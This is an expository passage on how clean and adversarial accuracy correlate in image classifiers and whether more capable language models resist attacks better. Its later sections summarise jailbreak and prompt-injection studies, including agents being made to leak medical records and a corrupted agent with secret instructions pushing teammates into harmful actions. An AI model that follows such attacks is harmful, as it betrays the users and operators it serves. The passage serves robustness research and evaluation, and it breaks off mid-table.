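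Selective publication can instead lower τ. Suppose that clean and robust accuracy were unrelated, and that half of all models were good and half poor on each measure. Researchers would rarely publish a model that is poor on both. If they published all the rest, three kinds would remain in equal numbers: good on both, good only on clean images, and good only under attack. Among these, τ-b is −0.5, entirely because the models that are poor on both are missing.

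Nobody knows how strong this filter is for real leaderboards, because the rejected models are not recorded. The effects of date, size and data are easier to check, since RobustBench lists each model's venue, design and notes on training data. Computing τ only over pairs from the same year, with similar designs and training data, would leave far fewer pairs, but they would be closer to the choices engineers face.

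## What a negative correlation says about a trade-off

Readers often take a negative τ between clean and robust accuracy as evidence that the two conflict. That could mean any of three things:

- *The ranking claim*: in a certain collection, the models with higher clean accuracy tend to have lower robust accuracy.
- *The training claim*: training a given network in a way that raises one accuracy lowers the other.
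- *The impossibility claim*: no model can be both highly accurate and highly robust on a given task.

τ bears directly on the ranking claim alone. A negative value doesn't establish either of the others, and a positive value doesn't refute them. With current methods, there is good evidence for the training claim on several image datasets. Researchers have proved the impossibility claim for invented tasks but not for photographs.

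### Lists of best compromises

Su and colleagues fitted their trend line to six non-dominated models, and τ among such models is always −1, apart from exact ties. Selecting only these models can change τ substantially, as ten CIFAR-10 networks show. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained one network in the standard way and nine with various defences, then attacked them all with ten-step PGD at about 8/255. Of the 45 pairs, 18 are concordant and 27 discordant, so τ is −0.2. Only four of the networks are non-dominated, with clean accuracies of 93.8%, 91.4%, 85.6% and 84.5% and robust accuracies of 0%, 22.1%, 46.6% and 48.6%. τ is −1 among these four and 0.07 among the other six.

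The slope of such a list is always negative, but its steepness is informative. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) plots the non-dominated results for networks adapted to five image datasets. On CIFAR-10, robustness stayed fairly stable as clean accuracy rose over its last two points, but the trade-off was steeper on Caltech256 and on datasets of bird species and dog breeds. The paper also measures the area under each curve, which grows when a method improves both accuracies.

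### Pooling standard and adversarially trained models

A negative τ can also come from mixing two groups that each have a positive one. Here are six invented models, with accuracies in per cent:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90 | 0.1 |
| Standard | 93 | 0.3 |
| Standard | 95 | 0.6 |
| Adversarial | 82 | 45 |
| Adversarial | 85 | 50 |
| Adversarial | 88 | 55 |

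Within each group, all three pairs are concordant and τ is 1. In each of the nine pairs between groups, the standard model has higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy. For the whole table, τ = (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Leaderboards of published models show the same pattern when they include standard models alongside adversarially trained ones.

If n models are split into two equal groups, and clean and robust accuracy order every pair the same way within a group and oppositely across groups, τ is −1/(n − 1), which is close to zero for large groups. With more groups, τ can be much lower. For k large groups of equal size, each less accurate and more robust than the last, τ approaches 2/k − 1, which is −0.6 for five groups. A collection that covers many strengths of adversarial training could therefore have a strongly negative τ even though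 clean and robust accuracy rank the models identically at every strength.

The nine discordant pairs reflect a real difference between the two kinds of training. But each pair compares two different networks, while the claim about training is about what happens to a single network.

### A task with a provable conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task for which they could prove the impossibility claim. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

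$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

The first feature matches the label with probability p, say 95%. Each of the others follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted slightly, by η, towards the label. One such feature barely helps predict the label, but the average of all d has a standard deviation of 1/√d. If η is 3/√d, the mean of this average is three standard deviations from zero, and its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time.

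An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η can move each weak feature 2η away from the label. Each weak feature then leans toward the wrong label, and their average gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. With d = 10,000, η is 0.03 and ε is 0.06, which is far too small to turn the first feature from +1 into −1. A classifier that uses only the first feature therefore has 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy.

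Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can do much better on one without losing the other. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For p = 0.95 the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

The 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. After the attack, the weak features of a +1 example look exactly like those of a −1 example, but its first feature is still +1 in 95% of cases. The 5% of unattacked −1 examples whose first feature is misleading look the same, so the classifier must treat both kinds alike. Answering +1 gets the attacked examples right and the unattacked ones wrong. This gains 19 points of robust accuracy for every point of clean accuracy lost, and no other choice gives a better rate.

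This reasoning applies to any classifier, however complex, and to any amount of training data. But the conflict is limited. A classifier can reach 95% on both clean and robust accuracy, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by at most five points.

The same paper has experimental evidence on the training claim, showing that adversarial training can raise or lower clean accuracy depending on the amount of data. With few training images, it raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The benefit shrank as the training set grew, and with the full set adversarial training lowered clean accuracy.

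### Natural error, boundary error and TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's robust error, the share of pictures it gets wrong under attack, into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

A model's *natural error* is the share of inputs it gets wrong without any attack. Its *boundary error* is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Robust error is the sum of the two, so a model with 94% clean and 70% robust accuracy has a natural error of 6%, a boundary error of 24% and a robust error of 30%. This equation is true of every model, including one that is excellent on both measures, so it doesn't imply a trade-off by itself.

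To show that the two parts can conflict, Zhang and colleagues divided the line from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can move any point into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always gives the same label has a natural and robust error of 50%. The perfect classifier's robust error is a little odd, though, because the moved point's true label has changed, and the classifier is marked wrong for giving the new one.

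Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term. It chooses the classifier f that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x), y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'} L(f(x), f(x'))\Big],$$

where x′ is any picture within ε of x. The first term penalises wrong answers on clean pictures. The second penalises a difference between the model's outputs for the clean and the attacked picture, which pushes the boundary away from the data. The weight 1/λ, which later papers call β, sets the balance. Zhang and colleagues trained one network design at ten weights and attacked it with 20-step PGD at about 8/255. These are five of the ten results on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

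| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.9 | 41.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

Each increase in the weight raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, so τ across the ten settings is −1. Here a negative τ supports the training claim, because the design, data and recipe stay the same and the list includes every setting tested, not just the best ones.

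As the weight on robustness increases, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a much smaller gain in robust accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 gained about 6.4 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, while raising it from 4 to 5 gained only 0.3. On MNIST, with a perturbation size of 0.1, going through the whole range of weights lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because digits are easier to classify.

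### Are the categories too close together?

In both invented tasks, the categories are close enough for an attacker to make some examples from different categories identical. Yang and colleagues checked whether this is true of real pictures by finding, for every training picture in four datasets, the nearest one from a different category. They measured distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. An attacker can make two pictures identical only if they are no more than 2ε apart.

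| Dataset | Usual ε | Closest pair from different categories | Distance divided by 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 |

The distances for the last two exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images. Risse and colleagues found a similar separation in a smaller CIFAR-10 sample.

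Yang and colleagues then proved that if the categories are at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy against any attack of size r. This classifier assigns each picture to the category with the nearest member. If an attacker moves a picture by less than r, the picture is still less than r from its own category and more than r from every other, so the label stays correct. They conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification and note that the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues is not separated in this way.

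The proof is sound, but the measurements don't show that its condition holds. The condition is that any two possible pictures from different categories are at least 2r apart, and the measurements cover only pictures in datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and argue that any closer pairs must be rare enough not to appear in test sets.

That isn't enough, because with thousands of features a sample can look well separated even when the underlying categories overlap. The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues is an example. If we draw 50,000 examples from it with d = 10,000 and ε = 0.06, every pair differs by independent noise in 10,000 features, so the largest difference in any one feature is bound to be big. By a rough calculation, even the closest pair with opposite labels would be more than 4 apart, or over 30 times 2ε. This sample would pass the separation test far more easily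 than CIFAR-10 does, yet no classifier for the task can be both 99% accurate and more than 19% robust.

The training results in the same paper are more informative. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.8% clean accuracy and about 93% accuracy under attack on its *training* pictures, compared with 83.5% and 43.5% on test pictures. The network design can therefore represent a function that is accurate on 50,000 pictures both with and without an attack, and the difficulty is generalizing to new pictures.

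If so, methods that improve performance on new pictures should raise both accuracies. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, to four robust training set-ups on both SVHN and CIFAR-10. Both accuracies rose in six of the eight cases. With TRADES at a weight of 3 on SVHN, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. In the other two cases, both on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by about 1.7 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.4 and 1.5 points.

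### Changing the definition of robustness

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blame part of the trade-off on the loss that adversarial training minimises. Write p_d(y|x) for the true probability of label y given picture x, and p_θ(y|x) for the model's estimate. The usual robust loss compares the model's output at the attacked picture x′ with the truth at the *original* picture:

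$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.7 at x and 0.9 at a nearby x′. A model that outputs these values still incurs a loss, because the formula compares its 0.9 with its 0.7. The true probabilities therefore don't minimise this loss, and training pushes the model towards outputs that change too little between nearby inputs.

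Pang and colleagues propose comparing the model's prediction at x′ with the true probabilities at x′, replacing p_d(y|x) with p_d(y|x′). They call this the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE. A model that outputs the true probabilities has zero error by this measure, so the best model for clean images is also the best under attack.

The paper tests models by the same standard as before, although its title might suggest a more lenient one. It assumes that the correct *label*, unlike its probability, doesn't change within ε of a picture, so robust accuracy keeps its usual meaning. This assumption also rules out the invented tasks in which the conflict is provable. The theory therefore shows that the old loss can create an unnecessary conflict, but it assumes that the task itself has no unavoidable conflict.

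Nobody can minimise SCORE directly on photographs, because the true probabilities are unknown. Pang and colleagues derived bounds suggesting that existing methods should measure distance differently, so they replaced KL with squared error. In TRADES, this change raised a small CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 81.5% to 83.5% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.1% to 49.4%, averaged over five runs. The robust gain is within the variation between runs, but the clean gain is much larger.

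With a larger network and a million synthetic images, lowering the weight from 6 to 3 raised clean accuracy from 86.6% to 88.6% and left AutoAttack accuracy at about 61%. Some of the loss in clean accuracy at the higher weight was therefore avoidable. At a weight of 2, clean accuracy rose a little further, but AutoAttack accuracy fell to 60.1%. Pang and colleagues accept that a trade-off remains in practice and attribute it to limited training data.

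### What exists and what training can find

A classifier that is both robust and accurate may exist even if no algorithm can learn it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a family of constructed tasks. In each task, one fragile feature always gives the correct label, so a simple linear classifier reaches 100% clean accuracy. A set of robust features also determines the label, so a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists too, but the rule linking these features to the label differs from task to task. Any learning algorithm gets less than 51% robust accuracy on average over the family, where guessing between the two labels would get 50%.

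The paper offers human vision as evidence that robust and accurate classifiers exist for photographs. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, which complicates this argument. The models may be more accurate because they use fragile features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that a classifier can be robust and have good accuracy, but perhaps not that it can be robust and match the clean accuracy of the best standard models.

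*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) studies how far robustness moves the ideal decision boundary when the classifier may take any form. For a fixed two-category task, it compares the boundary with the fewest clean errors to the one with the fewest errors under attack. The distance between them is at most a constant times ε if the categories meet along a smooth boundary, and at most a constant times √ε if that boundary has corners.

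The loss of clean accuracy should be even smaller than this distance. The two labels are almost equally likely close to the ideal boundary, so slightly misplacing the boundary loses little accuracy. For a smooth boundary, the loss should shrink roughly as ε².

Morris and colleagues contrast their result with earlier conflicts that hold only for simple classifiers. They include the example of Tsipras and colleagues among these, although the theorem about that example covers every classifier. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues hold the task fixed while ε shrinks, whereas Tsipras and colleagues choose ε large enough to reverse most of the features.

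The new bound is also of little use for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Its constant can grow in proportion to the number of input values, d, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and 3,072 times 8/255 is about 96. The version for finite training sets needs at least about (1/ε)^{1.5d} examples, a number with almost 7,000 digits in this case.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified network on data drawn from bell curves. It finds that, apart from one special case, adversarial training leaves the network's clean error above the minimum by a fixed amount, even with unlimited examples. This supports the training claim for that network and data, and is a reason not to assume that a shortage of data explains every trade-off.

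### A trade-off within networks and agreement between them

The training claim can be true of every network in a collection that has a positive τ. Four CIFAR-10 networks from Pang and colleagues show how. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent:

| Network | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 88.61 / 61.04 | 88.10 / 61.51 |
| WideResNet-70-16, which is larger | 89.01 / 63.35 | 88.57 / 63.74 |

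Within each row, a higher weight lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy, so τ is −1. Within each column, the larger network leads on both, so τ is +1. Across all four networks, three pairs are concordant and three discordant, so τ is 0. The differences within rows are only about half a point and could partly be chance. On CIFAR-100, the same four combinations show the same pattern within rows and columns, but the overall τ is 0.33 because the larger network's lead in clean accuracy is bigger there relative to the effect of the weight.

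A simple model makes the general point. Let a network's clean accuracy be s − t and its robust accuracy s + t, up to constants. Size and data determine s, which helps both accuracies, and the training weight determines t, which trades one for the other. If s and t vary independently across a collection, with standard deviations σ_s and σ_t, the Pearson correlation between the two accuracies is

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2 - \sigma_t^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_t^2}.$$

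If s varies three times as much as t, the correlation is 0.8, which corresponds to a τ of about 0.59 for normal data. If t varies three times as much as s, both values become negative. In both cases, each network trades one point of clean accuracy for one point of robust accuracy, so the sign of τ depends entirely on which networks are in the collection.

Published results contain both kinds of variation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a network with 93.1% clean and 71.6% AutoAttack accuracy, and a larger one with 93.7% and 73.7%. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), training a large network on a larger share of clean images raised its clean accuracy from 94.2% to 94.6% but lowered its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 48.3% to 46.6%. The same change to a smaller network raised its clean accuracy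 from 92.1% to 92.8% and its robust accuracy from 43.5% to 44.9%. Five of the six pairs among the four trained networks in this second paper are concordant, so τ is 0.67, even though the large network shows a trade-off. Both accuracies can improve, as they did for the smaller network, when a setting was badly chosen to begin with.

### An experiment that would separate the claims

One experiment could test the ranking and training claims, and partly test the impossibility claim. Researchers would train networks of several sizes on several amounts of data. For each combination, they would vary the weight on robustness from zero (standard training) to a high value, and repeat each run from several random starting points. They would measure every network with AutoAttack at the same ε and publish all the results, including the dominated ones.

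τ across all the runs would test the ranking claim, but only for that mix of networks. For the training claim, they would hold size and data fixed and check whether clean accuracy falls as the weight rises, by more than it varies between random starts. A fall would support the claim for that training method. As the dropout and squared-error results show, another method might improve both accuracies.

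Bunzel's comparison comes closest to this among published models, though only for clean accuracy. It includes 41 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, tested at 8/255, that each have a standard counterpart of exactly the same design with a published accuracy. All 41 have lower clean accuracy than their counterparts, by 2.2 to 15.8 points. Differences in training recipe make the size of the gap uncertain, but they are less likely to explain why every adversarially trained model has the lower accuracy.

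The impossibility claim is harder to test because no set of trained networks can prove it. A single network that matched the best standard model on clean pictures and kept nearly all of its correct answers under attack would refute the claim for that dataset and ε. If the gap stopped shrinking as networks and datasets grew, the claim would become more plausible, but a better training method might still close the gap. A proof would need information such as the share of all possible pictures whose true category can be altered by a change of size ε, which no dataset directly supplies.

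## Whether more capable language models resist attacks better

Language models perform many kinds of task, so no single accuracy can serve as clean accuracy. Researchers instead use a capability score, usually based on exam-style tests. In place of robust accuracy, they report the *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that get the model to do something its developer or operator forbids. Published correlations between capability score and attack success rate vary in sign, depending on the attack, the models and what counts as a success.

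Most of the attacks are of two kinds. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to fulfil a harmful request it should refuse. A *prompt injection* is an instruction that diverts the model from its task, often hidden in a web page or email that the model reads. Injections matter most for *agents*, which are models that can use tools to do things such as send messages or make purchases.

Attack success counts failures, so a negative correlation between capability and attack success means that more capable models tend to be more robust. Capability and attack success are also usually measured on different tasks. Clean and robust accuracy are equal when the attacker can change nothing, but a model's score on science questions has no such link to how often it refuses harmful requests. Even under a very weak attack, then, the models' ranking by robustness may differ from their ranking by capability.

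### Altered questions and jailbreaks

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether tests presented as safety benchmarks mostly measure capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then computed the first principal component, the weighted sum of the benchmarks along which the models differ most. The capability score of model i is

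$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j B_{ij},$$

where B is the rescaled score on benchmark j and w is that benchmark's weight. This one number accounts for 70.8% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. A Qwen-1.5 model with half a billion weights scores −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scores 4.85.

The group reported Spearman correlations, with every safety measure scored so that higher meant safer. The table reverses the signs of those correlations to show correlations with the failure rate. The second column uses the 21 models whose training computation the group could estimate.

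| Test | Capability and failure rate | Training computation and failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | −0.815 | −0.861 |
| AdvGLUE | −0.655 | −0.692 |
| AdvGLUE++ | −0.458 | −0.485 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | +0.314 | +0.152 |
| TAP, jailbreaks written by another model | +0.428 | +0.225 |
| GCG, meaningless suffixes found with gradients | +0.284 | +0.092 |

The first three tests are fixed sets of questions that people or programs designed to fool earlier models. A model fails by answering incorrectly, so more capable models unsurprisingly fail less often. The alterations make little difference to this pattern, since the correlation is −0.617 on the original questions behind AdvGLUE.

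In the jailbreak tests, where a failure is a harmful answer, the correlation between capability and failure changes sign. This evidence is weaker because only the TAP result is more than two standard deviations from zero, given that the coefficient for 26 models would have a standard deviation of 0.2 if capability and failure were unrelated. Ren and colleagues contrast static tests with dynamic attacks, but their jailbreaks were transfer attacks, which an attacker develops on one model and reuses on others. The results don't show what happens when an attacker adapts to each model.

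The same paper also reports a correlation of −0.418 between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD at 8/255 across 63 adversarially trained ImageNet models. The correlation was positive for Bunzel's ImageNet models, which were attacked at 4/255.

### Attacks that a weak model cannot follow

The correlation depends heavily on the attack in image models, and even more so in small language models. Wang, He and colleagues tested 59 open models with between 135 million and 5 billion weights in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2026). They put 70 harmful questions to each model, both as plain requests and through 11 other attack methods. The table gives the Spearman correlations of attack success with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and with the amount of text in its training data.

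| Attack | MMLU score | Amount of training text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | −0.71 | −0.49 |
| PEZ, meaningless text added to the request | −0.60 | −0.52 |
| Crescendo, a gradual conversation over several turns | +0.54 | +0.14 |
| SimpleAdaptive, a long template with an optimised ending | +0.55 | +0.15 |

The more capable model is harder to attack with plain requests in about 76% of pairs but easier to attack with Crescendo in about 69%, based on the rough conversion for normal data.

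The likely reason is that a model has to follow a complicated attack before the attack can work. MobiLlama-1B gave harmful answers to 64% of plain requests but only 9% of Crescendo conversations. A plain request would usually have succeeded, so the lower figure does not show that the model was safer. The model families that seemed to resist complex attacks also scored lowest on how relevant their answers were to the attacker's goal. Their low attack success is like the robust accuracy of an image network that gives every picture the same label, which attacks cannot lower because the output never changes.

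The sign of the correlation can also change within one model family. StableLM's 12-billion-parameter chat model answered 19% of plain harmful requests, compared with 76% for the 1.6-billion-parameter version. Under the SimpleAdaptive attack, the larger model failed 94% of the time and the smaller one 80%.

Averaging over attacks can hide opposing effects, where model size helps against some attacks and hurts against others. The correlation between model size and average attack success is +0.11, which is not statistically significant, but it is +0.50 under SimpleAdaptive.

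### Agents

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) presents BAD-ACTS, a benchmark that tests teams of agents in five simulated settings, such as travel planning and software development. In each team, one corrupted agent has secret instructions to make another agent carry out a harmful action. An attack counts as successful if at least one choice of corrupted agent leads to that action.

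Attack success rose from 67.6% for the Llama model with 8 billion weights to 81.7% for the one with 70 billion, and from 62.4% for GPT-4o-mini to 75.5% for GPT-4.1. A language model also graded the teams' work, and across the eight models tested, those whose teams did better work tended to have higher attack success rates. Qwen3, a reasoning model, was an exception, with the lowest overall rate at 40.1%, but it had the highest rate in travel planning, at 94.6%.

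This comparison is confounded because the corrupted agent runs on the same model as its targets, so a more capable target also faces a more capable attacker. Two further experiments in the paper avoid this problem by using a fixed injected instruction instead of an agent. When the instruction was in the user's request, the larger Llama model still failed more often (64.1% versus 52.0%). When it was in a tool's output, the gap was smaller (30.9% versus 27.5%). The attacker's skill therefore doesn't explain the whole difference between the two Llama models, although the larger one may just be better at carrying out any instruction, harmful or not.

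The result was slightly different with human attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several developers. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break stated rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. The agents ran on 22 models, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools.

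More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The average success rate per user session was 12.7%. The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and replayed them on 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With 10 to 100 attempts, most models broke them in nearly all scenarios. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without its unit and the number of attempts. With enough attempts, the rate is close to 100% for nearly every model, so it is of little use for ranking them.

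The organisers compared the average success rate of transferred attacks against each model with the model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They found a negative correlation, so more capable models tended to be more robust, but they judged it weak and inconsistent. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capability but very different robustness, and GPT-4.5 was much more capable than GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust.

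These pairs show that something besides capability matters, but they don't rule out a correlation. Nineteen models make 171 pairs, and if τ were −0.3, about 60 of them would still go against the trend. The comparison of o3-mini with o4-mini may also be uneven, because o4-mini was not in the competition and so participants developed none of the attacks against it.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a follow-up competition that focused on instructions hidden in outside material. The 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it, so these rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The organisers concluded that model family and training method determined robustness more than capability did.

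### The attacker's budget

Ten attempts with one attack can require far more computation than ten with another. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore plots attack success against the attacker's total computation, much as a robustness curve plots accuracy against ε. It summarises each curve by the computation at which the attack first reaches 50% success.

The table compares three Qwen2.5 models of different sizes under GCG and templates that disguise the request. It gives computation in trillions of arithmetic operations and success rates after ten steps.

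| Model size | GCG, computation to 50% | GCG, success | Templates, computation to 50% | Templates, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

GCG takes 20 times as many resources against the largest model as against the smallest, but the templates take only 2.8 times as many. An attacker who can choose would use the templates, so the largest model's resistance to GCG gives it little protection overall.

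Part of the twentyfold increase is arithmetic. Each GCG step tests 128 candidate suffixes and computes a gradient, which the group counts as three more passes through the model. For a model with N weights and a text of L tokens (words or parts of words), this costs about

$$(128 + 3) \times 2NL.$$

The compute required is proportional to N, so the same number of steps takes about 14 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest, even if both are equally easy to fool. The success rates after ten steps don't have this problem, and they show that the larger models did resist GCG better but hardly differed from the smaller ones under the templates.

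The absolute compute totals are also uncertain. A separate model with 8 billion parameters judges each answer, and by the paper's formula a single judgement takes at least 29 trillion operations, more than the published total of 8.2 trillion for the attack that uses the least compute.

Changing the attack budget can also reverse a ranking. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training, using an attack in which another model repeatedly rewords the request. The original was more robust at small budgets, but the safety-trained version was more robust at large ones. Under GCG, the safety-trained version was less robust at every budget, and after ten steps the attack succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 36% for the original. The group suggests this is because the safety training used natural-language attacks, which don't resemble GCG's suffixes.

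### Newer models

Results from 2026 still conflict on whether more capable models are more robust. In *INFUSE* (2026), a prompt-injection benchmark with 19 models, attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, compared with 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-nano. *Agent Against Agent* (2026), which used an automated attacker, instead found GPT-5 more robust than the less capable GPT-5-nano.

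*INFUSE* also includes a misleadingly low score. Attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 3.2% of runs, but a spending limit had cut its runs short. An agent that stops early can't complete the attacker's task, just as a model that misunderstands a jailbreak can't give a harmful answer.

The improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 may not come from greater capability. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on prompt injections from an automated attacker, and had used attacks from earlier versions of that attacker in training since GPT-5.2. Newer OpenAI models are therefore more capable and have also had more training against attacks, so a correlation across releases can't separate the two effects.

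### Capability, safety training and safeguards

Capability could be correlated with robustness without affecting it. Suppose capability has a correlation of 0.6 with a developer's safety effort, and safety effort has a correlation of −0.5 with attack success. If safety effort is the only link between capability and attack success, their correlation is 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.3.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing developers' safeguards, Davies presented results on capability and jailbreak resistance. More capable models resisted jailbreaks slightly better, but R² was only 0.097, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.31 between capability and attack success. If the data are normally distributed, the more capable model is the more robust one in about 60% of pairs.

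Models of the same size can differ widely in robustness depending on their training. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested the Tulu 3 model, which has 8 billion weights, at successive stages of its training. After ten steps, the template attack's success rate was 100% against the original network and 50% after training on example answers. It then rose to 67% after training on people's preferences and 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These last two stages raised attack success by 40 points, whereas it varied by only five points across the Qwen2.5 sizes.

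Wang and colleagues found similar effects. An extra stage of preference training raised one MiniCPM model's rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 19% to 46%. Attacks succeeded an average of 29% of the time against a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a larger model's reasoning, compared with 7% and 2% for two others of that size whose training included examples of reasoning about safety. The group calls its analysis largely observational, because public models often differ in ways their developers don't disclose.

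Developers can also make a service harder to attack without changing the model's capability, by running separate classifiers that detect and block harmful exchanges. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that for requests about biological misuse, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. Davies attributes differences of this size to targeted investment in classifiers and extra training, not to capability.

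Tests run through a developer's service measure the model together with any classifiers the developer runs alongside it, while tests of downloaded models usually measure the model alone. Combining both kinds of test in one sample creates the same problem as pooling standard and adversarially trained image models. If the most capable models are also the ones behind classifiers, they will look more robust even if they are no harder to attack without the classifiers. Developers could measure the classifiers' effect by running the same attacks on the same model with the classifiers on and off.

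## Choosing a model when robustness is required

Someone choosing an image model needs one good model, not a correct ranking of all the candidates. The *selection loss* measures how costly a choice is. It is the robust accuracy of the most robust candidate minus that of the chosen one. If model i has robust accuracy R_i and the chosen model is k,

$$\text{selection loss} = \max_i R_i - R_k.$$

Choosing a model by clean accuracy can lose 35 points of robust accuracy in one case and less than half a point in another, even among networks of the same designs. The loss depends mostly on how the networks were trained and which attack they must withstand.

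### What two architecture searches lost

Jung and colleagues ran four search programs on the standardly trained NAS-Bench-201 networks, first to find high clean accuracy and then high accuracy under FGSM at 1/255. Each program could look up at most 300 of the 6,466 designs, and results were averaged over 100 runs. The best program was local search, which repeatedly moves to a slightly different design that performs better. The table gives its results on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with all attacks at 1/255.

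| | Clean | FGSM | PGD | APGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local search on clean accuracy | 94.65 | 63.95 | 41.17 | 18.74 | 69.59 |
| Local search on FGSM accuracy | 93.86 | 69.10 | 48.27 | 23.18 | 69.47 |
| Best value in the collection | 94.68 | 69.24 | 58.85 | 54.02 | 73.61 |

The first search came within 0.03 points of the highest clean accuracy in the collection but had a selection loss of 35.3 points under APGD. The second came within 0.14 points of the highest FGSM accuracy. Compared with the first search's model, its model was 0.8 points less accurate on clean data and 4.4 points more accurate under APGD, which was still 30.8 points below the best. More searching would have helped neither, because they optimized clean and FGSM accuracy rather than accuracy under APGD.

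Each figure in the last row is the highest in its column, so the figures may come from different networks. The table doesn't give the clean accuracy of the network with 54.02% under APGD, which could be 60% or 92%. An engineer would want to know the best APGD accuracy among networks with, say, at least 93% clean accuracy. Anyone could look that up in the data that Jung and colleagues released.

Wu and colleagues ran similar searches on their adversarially trained versions of the same designs, with 100 runs of 150 look-ups each. Here the last row is the single network with the best average robust accuracy.

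| | Clean | PGD 3/255 | FGSM 8/255 | PGD 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
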